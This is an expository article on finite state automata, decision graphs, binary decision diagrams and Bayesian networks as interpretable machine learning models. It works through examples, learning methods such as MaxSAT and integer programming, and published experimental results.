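# Graphs and Finite State Automata as Interpretable Machine Learning Models

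## What makes a graph or an automaton a readable model

A machine learning model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, which a computer finds by fitting it to data. In a neural network, the rule consists of thousands to billions of numerical weights, and a person who looks at them cannot tell why one input led to "yes" and another to "no". Graphs and finite state automata are considered readable because a person can start at a node, use the input to choose which edge to follow, and arrive at the output.

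A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. An edge may have a label, and it may have a direction, so that it can be followed only one way. What a node represents depends on the model. In a decision graph, a relative of the decision tree, each node is a test on the input. In a Bayesian network, each node is a variable with a table of probabilities. In a finite state automaton, each node is a state of memory, and each input symbol moves the model along an edge to its next state. Automata are older than the field of machine learning. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described something close to them in 1943, and engineers have long used them to design circuits and software. Automata are also the easiest example of what "readable" could mean, because their full definition fits in a few lines.

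### The deterministic finite automaton

Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, define a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) as a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F):

- Q is a finite set of states.
- q₀ is the state in which every run begins.
- Σ is the alphabet, the finite set of symbols that can occur in the input.
- δ is the transition function. It takes a state and a symbol and returns exactly one next state.
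- F is the set of accepting states, a subset of Q.

Given a word σ₁σ₂…σₙ, the automaton starts in s₀ = q₀ and moves to sᵢ = δ(sᵢ₋₁, σᵢ) on reading each symbol σᵢ. It accepts the word if the last state sₙ is in F and rejects it otherwise. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) defines the DFA as a graph, with states as nodes and transitions as labelled, directed edges. A drawing of an automaton therefore specifies it completely.

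Take the alphabet {a, b} and the task of accepting exactly the words with an even number of a's. Two states are enough, E for "even so far" and O for "odd so far":

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (start) | O | E | yes |
| O | E | O | no |

On the word abba, the run starts in E. The first a leads to O, the two b's leave the automaton in O, and the last a leads back to E. E is accepting, so the automaton accepts the word, which has two a's. On bab, the run starts in E, stays there on the first b, goes to O on a, and stays in O on the final b. O is not accepting, so the automaton rejects the word.

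A reader can also prove that the automaton is right about every word by showing that it is in E exactly when the number of a's so far is even. This is true before the first symbol, since zero is even. Reading a b changes neither the state nor the number of a's, and reading an a switches the state and changes whether that number is even. So the claim holds for words of any length. Proving the same thing from the weights of a neural network trained on this task would take a good deal more work.

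The language of an automaton is the set of words it accepts, and a set of words is a regular language if it is the language of some finite automaton. The words with an even number of a's form a regular language, which can also be written as the regular expression b\*(ab\*ab\*)\*, where the star means "zero or more times". Shvo and colleagues point out that software can turn a DFA into a regular expression, a grammar or a formula of temporal logic without changing the language, but they concede that only some computer scientists can decipher the regular expression. Readability evidently depends on how a language is represented as well as on which language it is.

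A DFA accepts or rejects at the end of the input, while a Moore machine produces an output in every state, using a function from states to outputs in place of the accepting states. If E outputs "even" and O outputs "odd", the run on abba produces even, odd, odd, odd, even, including the start state's output. A DFA is a Moore machine with only two outputs, accept and reject. The more general form is useful when the outputs are actions, such as "turn left" in one state and "go forward" in another.

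An automaton's current state is its only record of the input so far, so a finite automaton cannot keep a count that has no upper bound. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the words made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's (the empty word, ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on). Suppose one with k states did. There are k + 1 words consisting of zero to k a's, which is more than the number of states, so two of them, with i and j a's, must lead to the same state. If i b's are then added to each, both runs end in the same state, and the automaton accepts both words or rejects both. But it should accept only the word with i a's. Checking that opening and closing brackets match also requires a count with no upper bound, so no finite automaton can do that either.

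Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, stress that finite automata nevertheless cover a lot, because they can recognise any language whose words and alphabet have a bounded size. That is correct, but a larger bound can require more states. By the argument above, an automaton that matches a's with b's up to a thousand of each needs at least 1,001 states. Its diagram would be too large to read, even though the rule fits in one English sentence. An automaton is therefore compact only when the task needs little memory, and this matters more for readability than the theoretical limit does.

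### Lipton's levels of transparency

People often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to correct this by separating transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact. He also divided transparency into three levels. These levels are still used in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts its candidate models by them on the grounds that inherently interpretable models are "far from homogeneous".

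A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The even-number automaton is easy to simulate because it has only two nodes and four edges, and each symbol takes one table lookup. Lipton adds that a model's size does not always match the length of its computation. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes although any one input visits only a dozen. Conversely, a tiny automaton needs 10,000 steps to process a word of 10,000 symbols, which is hard to follow even though each step is trivial.

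Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Here E and O have plain meanings, and the loops on b show that b's do not matter. But those meanings came with the example, whereas a learning algorithm returns numbered states. A person has to work out what each state means, such as "even so far" for state 0, and this may be easy or may have no good answer. The symbols need a meaning too. To forecast wind speeds, Hammerschmidt and colleagues clustered the measured speeds into a small alphabet, so a reader of the resulting automaton must first learn what each cluster stands for. Lipton's definition excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs for this reason.

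Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the learning algorithm. For a linear model, for instance, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. The criterion does not apply to an automaton drawn by hand, and whether a learned automaton meets it depends on the learning algorithm. Shvo and colleagues use an integer programming solver, which is guaranteed to find an optimal automaton under their objective if it has enough time and memory. Hammerschmidt and colleagues build a tree of all training sequences and repeatedly merge the pair of states with the best heuristic score, which does not guarantee an optimal automaton. Both methods could return the same two-state automaton, and a reader could not tell from the drawing which method had produced it.

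Later surveys changed Lipton's definition of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure the model uses to generate its output. Every automaton meets this definition, however large, because the procedure is always to look up the next state. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels of transparency as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The nesting is reasonable if the procedure is the run from input to output, but it fails under Lipton's definition, because a person can simulate a two-state automaton without knowing how an algorithm found it.

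Lipton concludes that no model is interpretable simply because of its type. He argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* gives the same warning about very large numbers of simple rules, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The same reasoning applies to automata, which are interpretable when they have few states and meaningful symbols. Experiments are needed to determine how few states are few enough.

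### Four properties that help a reader

Readability depends on more than size, though, since most people would not understand a short program in machine code. Hammerschmidt and colleagues named four properties of automata that help make them readable.

Automata can be drawn simply as directed graphs with labels, in which repeated behaviour appears as a loop. Every symbol triggers the same kind of step, so a person can check a run by eye and compare it with the run of another word. Automata are also generative, meaning that they can produce examples as well as classify them. In the even-number automaton, one can start in E, follow any edges, and stop on a return to E, which yields words such as bb, baa and abab. One can also use model checkers, programs that test whether a system has a stated property, to answer formal questions about all the words at once.

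The last property is an old and well-known theory. For example, to accept only words with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, the standard construction runs one automaton for each condition side by side and makes each pair of states into one new state, which gives four states. (With 0 and 1 as the letters, this is one of the seven languages in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.) The theory also guarantees that each regular language has a smallest DFA, unique except for the names of its states. Two people with different-looking automata for the same language can therefore reduce both to the same smallest DFA. Many other kinds of model have no such standard form.

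Of these properties, people usually have the drawing in mind, but it is the first to fail as the automaton grows. The generative property and the theory remain useful for much larger automata, because a model checker can handle an automaton that nobody could understand by looking at it. A person then reads the checker's answers instead of the graph, which gives a different and in some cases perhaps better kind of understanding.

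Hammerschmidt and colleagues do not conclude that automata are interpretable as such, because they think interpretation is defined by the user's need and intention rather than by the model or the algorithm. In one of their cases, engineers looked at an automaton learned from a printer's controller and spotted deadlocks that were hard to see in the raw data. In another, biologists could compare a learned automaton of the yeast cell cycle with the cycle they already knew. The engineers wanted to find faults and the biologists wanted agreement with existing knowledge, so a drawing that served one group might have been useless to the other. Hammerschmidt and colleagues argue that the four properties matter most when the data carry no labels, since it is then hard to write down a clear objective and a person has to judge the result. Shvo and colleagues, writing about classification, similarly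 argue that how well an explanation works depends on the user, the domain and the task. Both papers give good reasons to expect readability, but neither tests it with readers.

### The model itself, or a picture of another model

All of this assumes that the automaton in the drawing makes the decisions. That is true of an inherently interpretable model, whose own structure shows how it reaches its outputs, but not of a surrogate model, a simpler model that people build to imitate another and study in its place. A surrogate's success is measured by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which its output agrees with that of the model it imitates.

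The same two-state drawing can be the model itself or a description of another model. Suppose one team learns the even-number automaton from labelled words and uses it as its model. A second team trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence symbol by symbol and keeps its memory in a list of numbers, and then extracts the same automaton from the network. The two drawings are equally simulatable because the graph is the same. But if the network miscounts on words of more than 200 symbols, the second team's drawing is wrong about its system on those words, while the first team's is correct about its system on every word. The second drawing's fidelity could still be 100 per cent in a test that used only short words.

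Surveys have not clearly distinguished these cases. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges the terms of more than 50 earlier surveys into one scheme. Its list of models that the literature considers inherently transparent includes decision trees, rules, Bayesian networks, linear models, graphs and finite state automata. It cites several experimental evaluations for trees and rules, "Xie et al. (2020)" as an example for graphs, and the 2018 journal version of the study by Wang and colleagues for automata.

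Both cited works discuss graphs or automata derived from neural networks. The work by Xie and others is *Explainable Deep Learning*, a guide to explaining deep networks whose current version lists its authors as Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020). It covers graphs and automata under model distillation, which means training a readable model to mimic a network. The graphs come from image classifiers and the automata from recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues also extract their automata from trained recurrent networks. In their survey *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) call automata "inherently interpretable" and then immediately discuss work that extracts them from recurrent networks.

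What probably happened is that researchers who extract automata from networks justified the effort by saying that automata are easy to read, and a survey then recorded this as a fact about automata and left out the network. It may well be true. Ras and colleagues also describe the distilled model as inherently explainable, and an automaton is equally readable whatever its origin. But Schwalbe and Finzel have a separate category for surrogates, under explanations made after training, and the cited examples fit better there. A reader of an extracted automaton understands the automaton, but whether this amounts to understanding the network is a further claim. Ras and colleagues are careful about it, and describe the explanation a distilled model gives as a hypothesis about why the network chose a label. Wang and colleagues even found cases in which the extracted automaton was more accurate than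 its source network on long sequences. This helps anyone who wants to use the automaton but is a problem for anyone who wants it to explain the network, because the two must disagree on some of those sequences.

A graph or automaton offered as interpretable may be the model itself or a picture of another model, and we can tell which by changing an edge. For example, we could redirect the edge for a that leads from O back to E so that it stays in O. If the automaton is the model, the system will now accept only words with no a's, but if it is a picture, the system will behave as before and the picture will be less accurate.

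## Decision graphs, in which branches can rejoin

Many different words lead to the same state of an automaton, so two states are enough to check the number of a's in a word of any length. The branches of a decision tree, by contrast, never rejoin. Each inner node tests one feature of the input, each answer leads down a separate branch, and the leaf at the end gives the class. If the same test is needed after two different sequences of answers, the tree must therefore contain it twice.

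Take four yes/no features, x₁ to x₄, and the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A tree that tests the pairs in order begins with x₁. If x₁ is 1 it tests x₂, and if x₂ is also 1 the answer is yes. In the remaining cases (x₁ = 0, or x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0) the answer depends only on x₃ and x₄, and the tree needs the same two tests under each of them. That makes two nodes for the first pair and two copies of two nodes for the second, six in total. If branches can rejoin, one copy is enough, and the graph has four nodes:

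| Node | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (start) | x₃ | x₂ |
| x₂ | x₃ | answer yes |
| x₃ | answer no | x₄ |
| x₄ | answer no | answer yes |

With a third pair, x₅ and x₆, the tree has 2 + 2 × 6 = 14 nodes and the graph has six. With n pairs, the tree has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 nodes and the graph has 2n, so for ten pairs the tree needs 2,046 nodes and the graph needs 20.

This repetition is called replication. Hu, Huguet and Siala (2022), in *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for classification*, list it as one of two major flaws of decision trees, along with fragmentation, where only a few training examples reach some of the leaves. The two are connected because copies of a test divide the training examples between them. If there are 1,600 training examples and every combination of x₁ to x₄ is equally common, 800 examples reach one copy of the x₃ test and 400 reach the other,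 whereas all 1,200 reach the shared node in the graph. With three pairs, the four copies of the last test get 400, 200, 200 and 100 examples, and the shared node gets 900. A learning algorithm that has only 100 examples is more likely to mistake noise for a pattern, so copies that should be identical may come out different, and the reader then cannot see that they were meant to be the same rule.

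Some rules need much larger trees than this one. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, mention "exclusive or" patterns and rules about how many features are present, which can require exponentially many leaves. For example, a tree might check whether an even number of ten features are 1. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so every path must test all ten, and the tree has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests. A graph needs only 19 tests, one for the first feature and two for each of the other nine ("even so far" and "odd so far"). This graph is the earlier two-state automaton unrolled over ten steps.

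### Decision graphs and binary decision diagrams

*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) defines a decision graph as a directed graph with a single root and no cycles. Each inner node has a feature, each terminal node has a class, and each edge has a set of values for its starting node's feature. The sets on the edges that leave a node must divide up the values that can still occur there, with no gaps or overlaps, and every path from the root to a terminal node must be one that some input can follow. Every input therefore reaches exactly one terminal node. A decision tree is a decision graph in which no node has more than one incoming edge.

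A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a decision graph for yes/no features and two classes. Hu and colleagues, like most people who work with BDDs, require them to be ordered and reduced. In an ordered diagram, features appear in the same order on every path, and each appears at most once. A reduced diagram has no node whose two edges lead to the same place and no two nodes with identical graphs below them. Once the order is fixed, each yes/no function has exactly one such diagram, just as each regular language has one smallest DFA. This is because, in both cases, two input sequences lead to the same node exactly when every possible continuation has the same effect after both.

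Without a fixed order the diagram is no longer unique, and a bad order can remove the whole advantage over the tree. In the earlier rule with three pairs, testing x₁, x₃ and x₅ before their partners x₂, x₄ and x₆ leaves every pair incomplete after three tests. Each of the eight combinations of answers then leaves a different rule for the remaining features, so no branches can merge up to that point. The layers of the diagram have 1, 2, 4, 4, 2 and 1 nodes, 14 in total, as many as in the tree. For ten pairs, the same kind of order gives 2,046 nodes instead of 20.

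One way to avoid a bad order is to let different paths test variables in different orders, which makes the diagram a free BDD. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen, 2026) searches for such orders, but aims for the diagram with the lowest expected cost rather than the smallest one. The rule is given in advance, not learned from data. The paper's example is the rule "(A or B or C) and (not A or D)", where observing C costs 10, observing any other variable costs 1, and all values are equally likely. A diagram that tests B before C when A is false has an expected cost of 4.5, while one that tests C first has an expected cost of 6.75. Both diagrams have four tests, so counting nodes would miss the difference, which could matter a good deal if C is an expensive medical test.

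### Learning by splitting and merging

The usual learners for decision trees, such as ID3 and CART, put all training examples at the root, choose the test that best separates the classes, and repeat this at each new node. Learning a graph requires a second operation that joins branches. In the early 1990s, Jonathan Oliver proposed an algorithm that repeatedly merges nodes, and argued that graphs are especially suitable for rules made of alternatives joined by "or". *Optimal Decision Diagrams for Classification* (Florio, Martins and colleagues, 2022) describes the early work as following the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its errors. A merge is then worthwhile if it removes more bits from the description of the graph than it adds to the description of the errors.

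Ron Kohavi first built graphs from the bottom up, and in 1995 published a top-down method with Chia-Hsin Li, which Hu and colleagues describe in detail. It has three steps:

1. Choose a sequence of features by how much information each one adds about the class.
2. Grow a tree in which every node at a given level tests the same feature, and mark nodes that no training example reaches as "unknown".
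3. Merge subtrees that are identical or compatible. Two subtrees are compatible if at least one of them is unknown, or if they test the same feature and the subtrees below are compatible in turn.

For example, suppose two subtrees both test x₄. One has "no" for 0 and "unknown" for 1, and the other has "unknown" for 0 and "yes" for 1. They merge into a single test with "no" for 0 and "yes" for 1. The merged test gives answers for inputs that nobody observed, on the assumption that the two groups of inputs behave alike. These guesses may be good, but the finished graph doesn't show which answers were guessed.

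Splitting and merging are still in use. The learner in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) adds a merge step to ID3 so that it produces a graph instead of a tree. But Florio and colleagues think the main obstacle to decision graphs has been the difficulty of learning them. Most older methods grow a tree and then turn it into a graph, often keeping the tree's order of tests because finding a good order is a hard combinatorial problem. Choices made before merging therefore affect what the graph can express. The two learners below leave these choices to a general-purpose solver.

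### Learning a diagram with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of conditions on true/false variables and looks for values that meet all of them. Hu and colleagues use the fact that a BDD of depth H, which tests at most H features, is equivalent to an ordered list of H features and a truth table with one row for each combination of their values, 2^H rows in total. Their solver searches for the list and the table, and a simple procedure then turns the table into a reduced diagram. The encoding has three groups of variables:

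- One group records which feature has which position in the order. Every position must have exactly one feature, and no feature may have two positions.
- Another group holds the outputs in the truth table. The two halves of the table must differ, since the first test would otherwise be useless.
- The last group holds, for each training example, its values on the chosen features. The conditions tie these values to the choice of features and require that the row they select has the example's class as its output.

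The paper's worked example has eight training examples with four features, f₁ to f₄, and H is 2. The solver selects f₁ and f₂ and assigns the outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0 to the rows 00, 01, 10 and 11. The resulting diagram tests f₁ first and returns "no" if f₁ is 1. Otherwise it tests f₂ and returns "yes" only if f₂ is 0. The diagram classifies all eight examples correctly.

A small diagram can rarely classify real data perfectly, so Hu and colleagues also use MaxSAT, in which all hard conditions must hold and as many soft conditions as possible should hold. The conditions on the structure are hard and those on the classes are soft. Each misclassified example breaks exactly one soft condition, so the solver minimises the number of training errors rather than the number of nodes. The diagrams are small because H is small and because the reduction that follows removes duplicates.

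H has to stay small because each training example adds a condition for every row of the table, which means 64 conditions at depth 6 and more than a million at depth 20. Running time also depends on how the conditions are written. An earlier version of the encoding, which had no variables for the examples' values, took an average of 10,224 seconds to find the shallowest diagram without training errors on a fifth of a breast cancer dataset. The improved version took 55 seconds.

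In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used 15 datasets with 148 to 8,124 examples, depths from 2 to 6, and a 15-minute solver limit. They compared their diagrams with decision trees of the same maximum depth, also optimised by a MaxSAT solver. Test accuracy was mostly close, and the diagrams always had fewer nodes. However, the counts exaggerate the diagrams' size advantage because they include terminal nodes. A tree with s tests has s + 1 leaves, while a diagram with any number of tests has only two terminal nodes. The table gives test accuracy for a few cases, with the number of tests calculated from the published node counts.

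| Dataset and depth | Diagram: accuracy | Diagram: all nodes | Diagram: tests | Tree: accuracy | Tree: all nodes | Tree: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Cleveland), 3 | 83.4% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 76.6% | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| Chess endgames, 3 | 90.4% | 5.3 | 3.3 | 93.8% | 12.4 | 5.7 |
| Annealing of steel, 6 | 83.7% | 14.7 | 12.7 | 85.8% | 39.2 | 19.1 |
| Car evaluation, 6 | 93.0% | 13.4 | 11.4 | 95.1% | 32.0 | 15.5 |
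| Tic-tac-toe, 6 | 80.1% | 24.2 | 22.2 | 80.9% | 38.1 | 18.6 |

By this count the saving is smaller, and on tic-tac-toe the diagram has more tests than the tree. Part of the explanation is that a diagram of depth 2 can use only two features, whereas a tree of depth 2 can use three, one at the root and a different one on each side. On the chess data this made a difference of about ten percentage points at depth 2 (77.0 per cent for the diagram against 86.9 for the tree). The restriction may have helped on the heart disease data, where the two models fitted the training data about equally well but the diagram did better on new patients.

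The method's weak point is its running time. The solver proved that it had found the best diagram on nearly all datasets at depth 2, but from depth 4 on it usually ran into the time limit. On a dataset of DNA sequences with 287 yes/no features, test accuracy fell from 88.0 per cent at depth 4 to 61.9 per cent at depth 6. Training accuracy fell too, which shows that the search was unfinished, because the best diagram of depth 6 must fit the training data at least as well as the best one of depth 4. The optimised trees lost accuracy in the same way. Hu and colleagues eased the problem by running CART first and giving the solver only the features that CART used. At depth 4 this raised accuracy on the DNA data to 92.9 per cent with about seven nodes. CART's own tree reached 95.3 per cent, but with about 29 nodes.

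### Learning a diagram with an integer program

Florio and colleagues wrote the learning problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. The user supplies a skeleton, which fixes the number of layers and the maximum number of nodes in each. The solver then determines which nodes to use, how to connect them and what each node tests.

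The program treats each training example as one unit of flow that enters at the root and leaves at a terminal node. For every node and example, variables record whether the example passes through the node and on which side of its test it leaves. The flow into a node must equal the flow out. Other variables record which nodes are in use and which connections exist. Each node in use has exactly one outgoing connection for each side of its test, and examples can move only along existing connections. Two connections can lead to the same node, which makes the result a graph rather than a tree. Each test compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and the constraints send every example to the side determined by its feature values. Users who prefer simple tests can add a constraint that allows only one feature per node.

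The objective to be minimised is

(misclassified examples ÷ all examples) + α × (nodes in use ÷ nodes available),

where both node counts leave out the root and the terminal nodes. The number α sets the price of a node. With 15 inner nodes in the skeleton, 14 of them are optional, so at α = 0.1 an additional node is worth having only if it corrects more than 0.7 per cent of the training examples. At α = 1 it must correct more than 7 per cent. Unlike the MaxSAT objective, this one rewards small diagrams directly.

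To solve the program, a heuristic first builds diagrams from the top down for 60 seconds. When a layer is too narrow for all the branches that arrive, the heuristic merges the pair whose union loses the least information about the class. The commercial solver Gurobi then spends up to 600 seconds trying to improve on the best of these diagrams or to prove that nothing better exists.

Florio and colleagues tested this on 54 public datasets of 47 to 6,435 examples, each randomly divided five times into training, validation and test data. They tried four skeletons with 15 inner nodes each, ranging from short and wide (1-2-4-8) to long and narrow (1-2-2-2-2-2-2-2). For comparison, they used the same program to find optimal trees with the 1-2-4-8 skeleton. Gurobi proved optimality in 32 per cent of all runs, and in 58 per cent it either proved optimality or improved on the heuristic. The problem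 was harder with many examples, but the number of features made little difference.

| Type of test | Trees: average test accuracy | Diagrams: average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Single feature | 79.5% | 79.9% |

The advantage for weighted sums is statistically significant, and it grows to 1.9 points on 18 datasets where the solver worked well and the models were not trivial. With single features, allowing branches to rejoin gained little or no accuracy, and the difference is not significant. This is disappointing for anyone who wants readable diagrams, because a weighted-sum test such as "is 0.4 times age minus 0.7 times income above 0.1?" is much harder to understand than a single-feature test such as "is age above 40?".

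There are also reasons to discount the significant result somewhat. The validation data were used to choose among four skeletons for the diagrams, whereas the trees had only one. On two of the artificial "monks" datasets, both kinds of model scored below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes, so something probably went wrong with those data. These two datasets account for about a fifth of the average gain.

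The evidence that diagrams fragment the data less is stronger. On a dataset of teaching evaluations, for example, the tree and the diagram both had seven inner nodes, but the diagram spread the training examples more evenly over them. The program can also require a minimum share of the examples to pass through every node in use. Raising that share from 5 to 20 per cent lowered the diagrams' accuracy by only half a percentage point. With the higher minimum, each test is based on at least a fifth of the training data, so a reader has less reason to worry that it reflects a few odd cases.

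### Work in 2025 and 2026

Vidal and Ferry's survey of July 2026 lists three ways of learning optimal decision diagrams: MaxSAT, integer programming and a 2025 branch-and-bound method by Christian Komusiewicz and colleagues, which searches through partial solutions and discards those that cannot lead to an optimum. The list for optimal trees is far longer, and most research has been on trees. Vidal and Ferry add that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where large ensembles of trees still dominate. The same is probably true of single diagrams, given how close diagrams and trees are in the experiments above.

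Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, used the integer program to find out how much diagrams can differ when they are almost equally accurate. One of their three datasets records whether credit card customers in Taiwan defaulted. Using 500 training examples, they searched for diagrams with at most seven inner nodes that kept at least 99 per cent of the best diagram's gain in accuracy over always predicting the more common class. The most extreme of these diagrams in one direction predicted default for women 28 percentage points more often than for men. The most extreme in the other direction predicted it for men 19 points more often than for women. (Both figures are averages over five samples and refer to the training data.) A person who reads one of these diagrams learns exactly how it treats customers, but can't conclude that the data required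 this treatment, because the solver could have returned a diagram that does the opposite with almost the same accuracy.

People also draw decision diagrams by hand, and Japanese public health services often use these to decide whom to advise to see a medical worker after a health check. *Structure-Aware Optimization of Decision Diagrams for Health Guidance via Integer Programming* (Shimaoka, Kurume and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that improves an existing diagram while keeping it close to the original, on the grounds that dramatic changes would confuse the people who already use it. At each test, the program may add, remove or exchange one condition. In one simulated case with four tests and two outcomes, it changed a single node, adding an earlier visit to a doctor as a second condition. The number of people who responded to the advice doubled from 18 to 36, and the cost rose by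 two thirds. Solving took between one second and 36 minutes for diagrams of six to eight nodes. The task differs from learning a classifier because there are no class labels to predict.

### What a shared node costs the reader

Langlade and colleagues write that merging branches improves interpretability because it avoids replication and fragmentation. They did not test this with readers, and whether merging helps depends on what the reader wants to do.

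Merging does not change how a reader follows a single input from the root to its class, because the input passes through the same tests in the same order whether or not other inputs share some of the nodes. It does make an overview easier, since a drawing with 20 nodes is easier to take in than one with 2,046. However, it makes it harder to see which cases reach a node in the middle. In a tree, one rule describes those cases, which is the list of test results on the only path to that node. In the graph for two pairs, the x₃ node already has two such lists, and in the graph for ten pairs, the first test of the last pair has 512. The ten-pair graph and its tree contain the same 2,047 complete paths from the root to an answer, so merging shortens the drawing but not the list of rules.

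*GRAFT-ATHENA* (2026), which describes teams of AI agents that develop numerical methods, reports the same problem in graphs of methods rather than classifiers. A node with several parents has a different role on each incoming path, so its meaning depends on the path. The designers therefore converted their graph to a tree, in which every node has at most one parent, and recorded the removed connections as a separate set of rules.

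That would be a poor choice for the rule with ten pairs, because the shared nodes have simple meanings. In all 512 histories that lead to the last pair, no earlier pair was complete, and this is easier to remember than any one history. Similarly, a reader of the even-number graph needs to remember only "even so far" or "odd so far". A merge helps the reader when a short description covers all the histories it joins, as happens in these examples because of how the rules are structured.

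Learned graphs come with no such guarantee. Kohavi and Li's method may join two subtrees because no data reached one of them. The heuristic of Florio and colleagues joins branches when a layer has no room for more nodes, and picks the pair with the most similar mix of classes. In a credit model, for example, applicants with a low income and no debts might share a node with applicants who have a high income and many debts, and the next test might be the length of their employment. The merge may make statistical sense, since both groups may carry a similar risk that depends on employment in a similar way. But the node can only be described by listing the paths that lead to it, and after a few more merges the list would be too long to keep in mind. The reader can always unfold that part of the graph into a tree, but this brings back the repeated tests that the merge had removed.

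## Bayesian networks as readable classifiers

The nodes of a Bayesian network are variables, such as a disease and the results of two tests. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The network outputs a probability, and it becomes a classifier when someone picks one variable as the class and sets a threshold, such as "treat if the probability of disease is at least 50 per cent". A person reading a decision graph can follow one path to a class and ignore the rest, but a Bayesian network has no such path.

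### From the tables to a probability

The arrows of a Bayesian network must not form a cycle. The probability of any complete combination of values is then the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This factorisation greatly reduces the number of probabilities the model needs. For 17 yes/no variables, a table of all combinations has 131,072 entries, while a network in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 68 probabilities, four per variable.

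Take an invented disease with two tests, and arrows from the disease to each test:

| Variable | Parent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ill | none | 10% |
| Blood test is positive | disease | 90% if ill, 20% if healthy |
| Scan is positive | disease | 80% if ill, 10% if healthy |

Suppose both tests are positive. The probability of illness and two positive results is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, and the probability of health and two positive results is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018. The probability of illness given these results, called the posterior probability, is therefore 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.018), or 80 per cent.

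If the patient has had only the blood test, the scan's table can be left out of the calculation, because its entries for "positive" and "negative" add up to one. The posterior is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18), or 33 per cent. A decision graph that tests the scan cannot classify this patient. A negative scan after the positive blood test would bring the probability back to exactly 10 per cent.

### What a reader can see without arithmetic

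Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. The two tests are not independent, since a positive blood test raises the probability of a positive scan from 17 to 33 per cent. But once we know the patient is ill, the scan has an 80 per cent chance of being positive whatever the blood test showed. A reader can see this independence from the arrows alone, because the only connection between the tests runs through the disease.

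The general rule, called d-separation, depends on how the arrows meet along a connection. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the connection between A and C. In a collider (A → B ← C), the connection is blocked until we learn something about B or one of its descendants. For example, suppose that flu and a bacterial infection are independent, that each affects 10 per cent of people, and that fever occurs exactly when at least one of them is present. Among people with fever, 53 per cent have flu. If we then learn that a feverish patient has the bacterial infection, the probability of flu falls back to 10 per cent, since the infection already accounts for the fever.

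If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent whatever numbers the probability tables contain. An open path doesn't guarantee that they are dependent, because the numbers can happen to cancel out. We can therefore draw stronger conclusions from missing arrows than from the ones that are drawn, although most readers will probably look at those.

### From naive Bayes to free structures

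The disease network is a naive Bayes classifier, in which the class is the only parent of every feature and there are no other arrows. With 16 yes/no features and two classes, it needs just 33 probabilities. Its weakness is that it assumes the features are independent given the class. If someone enters the same positive blood test twice, as two separate tests, the probability of illness rises from 33 to 69 per cent, although the second entry adds no information. Features that partly overlap cause a smaller error of the same kind.

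A tree-augmented network, which Nir Friedman, Dan Geiger and Moises Goldszmidt proposed in 1997, relaxes the assumption a little. Each feature may have one other feature as a parent in addition to the class, and the arrows among the features form a tree. The learner measures how much information the features in each pair give about each other once the class is known, and keeps the tree with the largest total. With 16 yes/no features, the network needs 63 probabilities. In a freely learned network, arrows may connect any variables as long as they form no cycle, and the class may have parents of its own. If all the other variables are known, the class depends only on its parents, its children and its children's other parents, so a reader can ignore the rest.

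### Learning the arrows from data

A score-based learner rates whole graphs and looks for the best one. According to *An Efficient Procedure for Computing Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2024), a Bayesian score measures how probable a structure is given the data. Fit alone would be a bad score because adding an arrow never worsens the fit to the training data. A common approximation of the Bayesian score therefore subtracts ½ ln N from the log-likelihood for every free probability in the tables, where N is the number of records.

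Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so most learners search greedily. *Bayesian probabilistic models for corporate context* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which adds, deletes or reverses one arrow at a time until no change improves the score. The result may be a local optimum.

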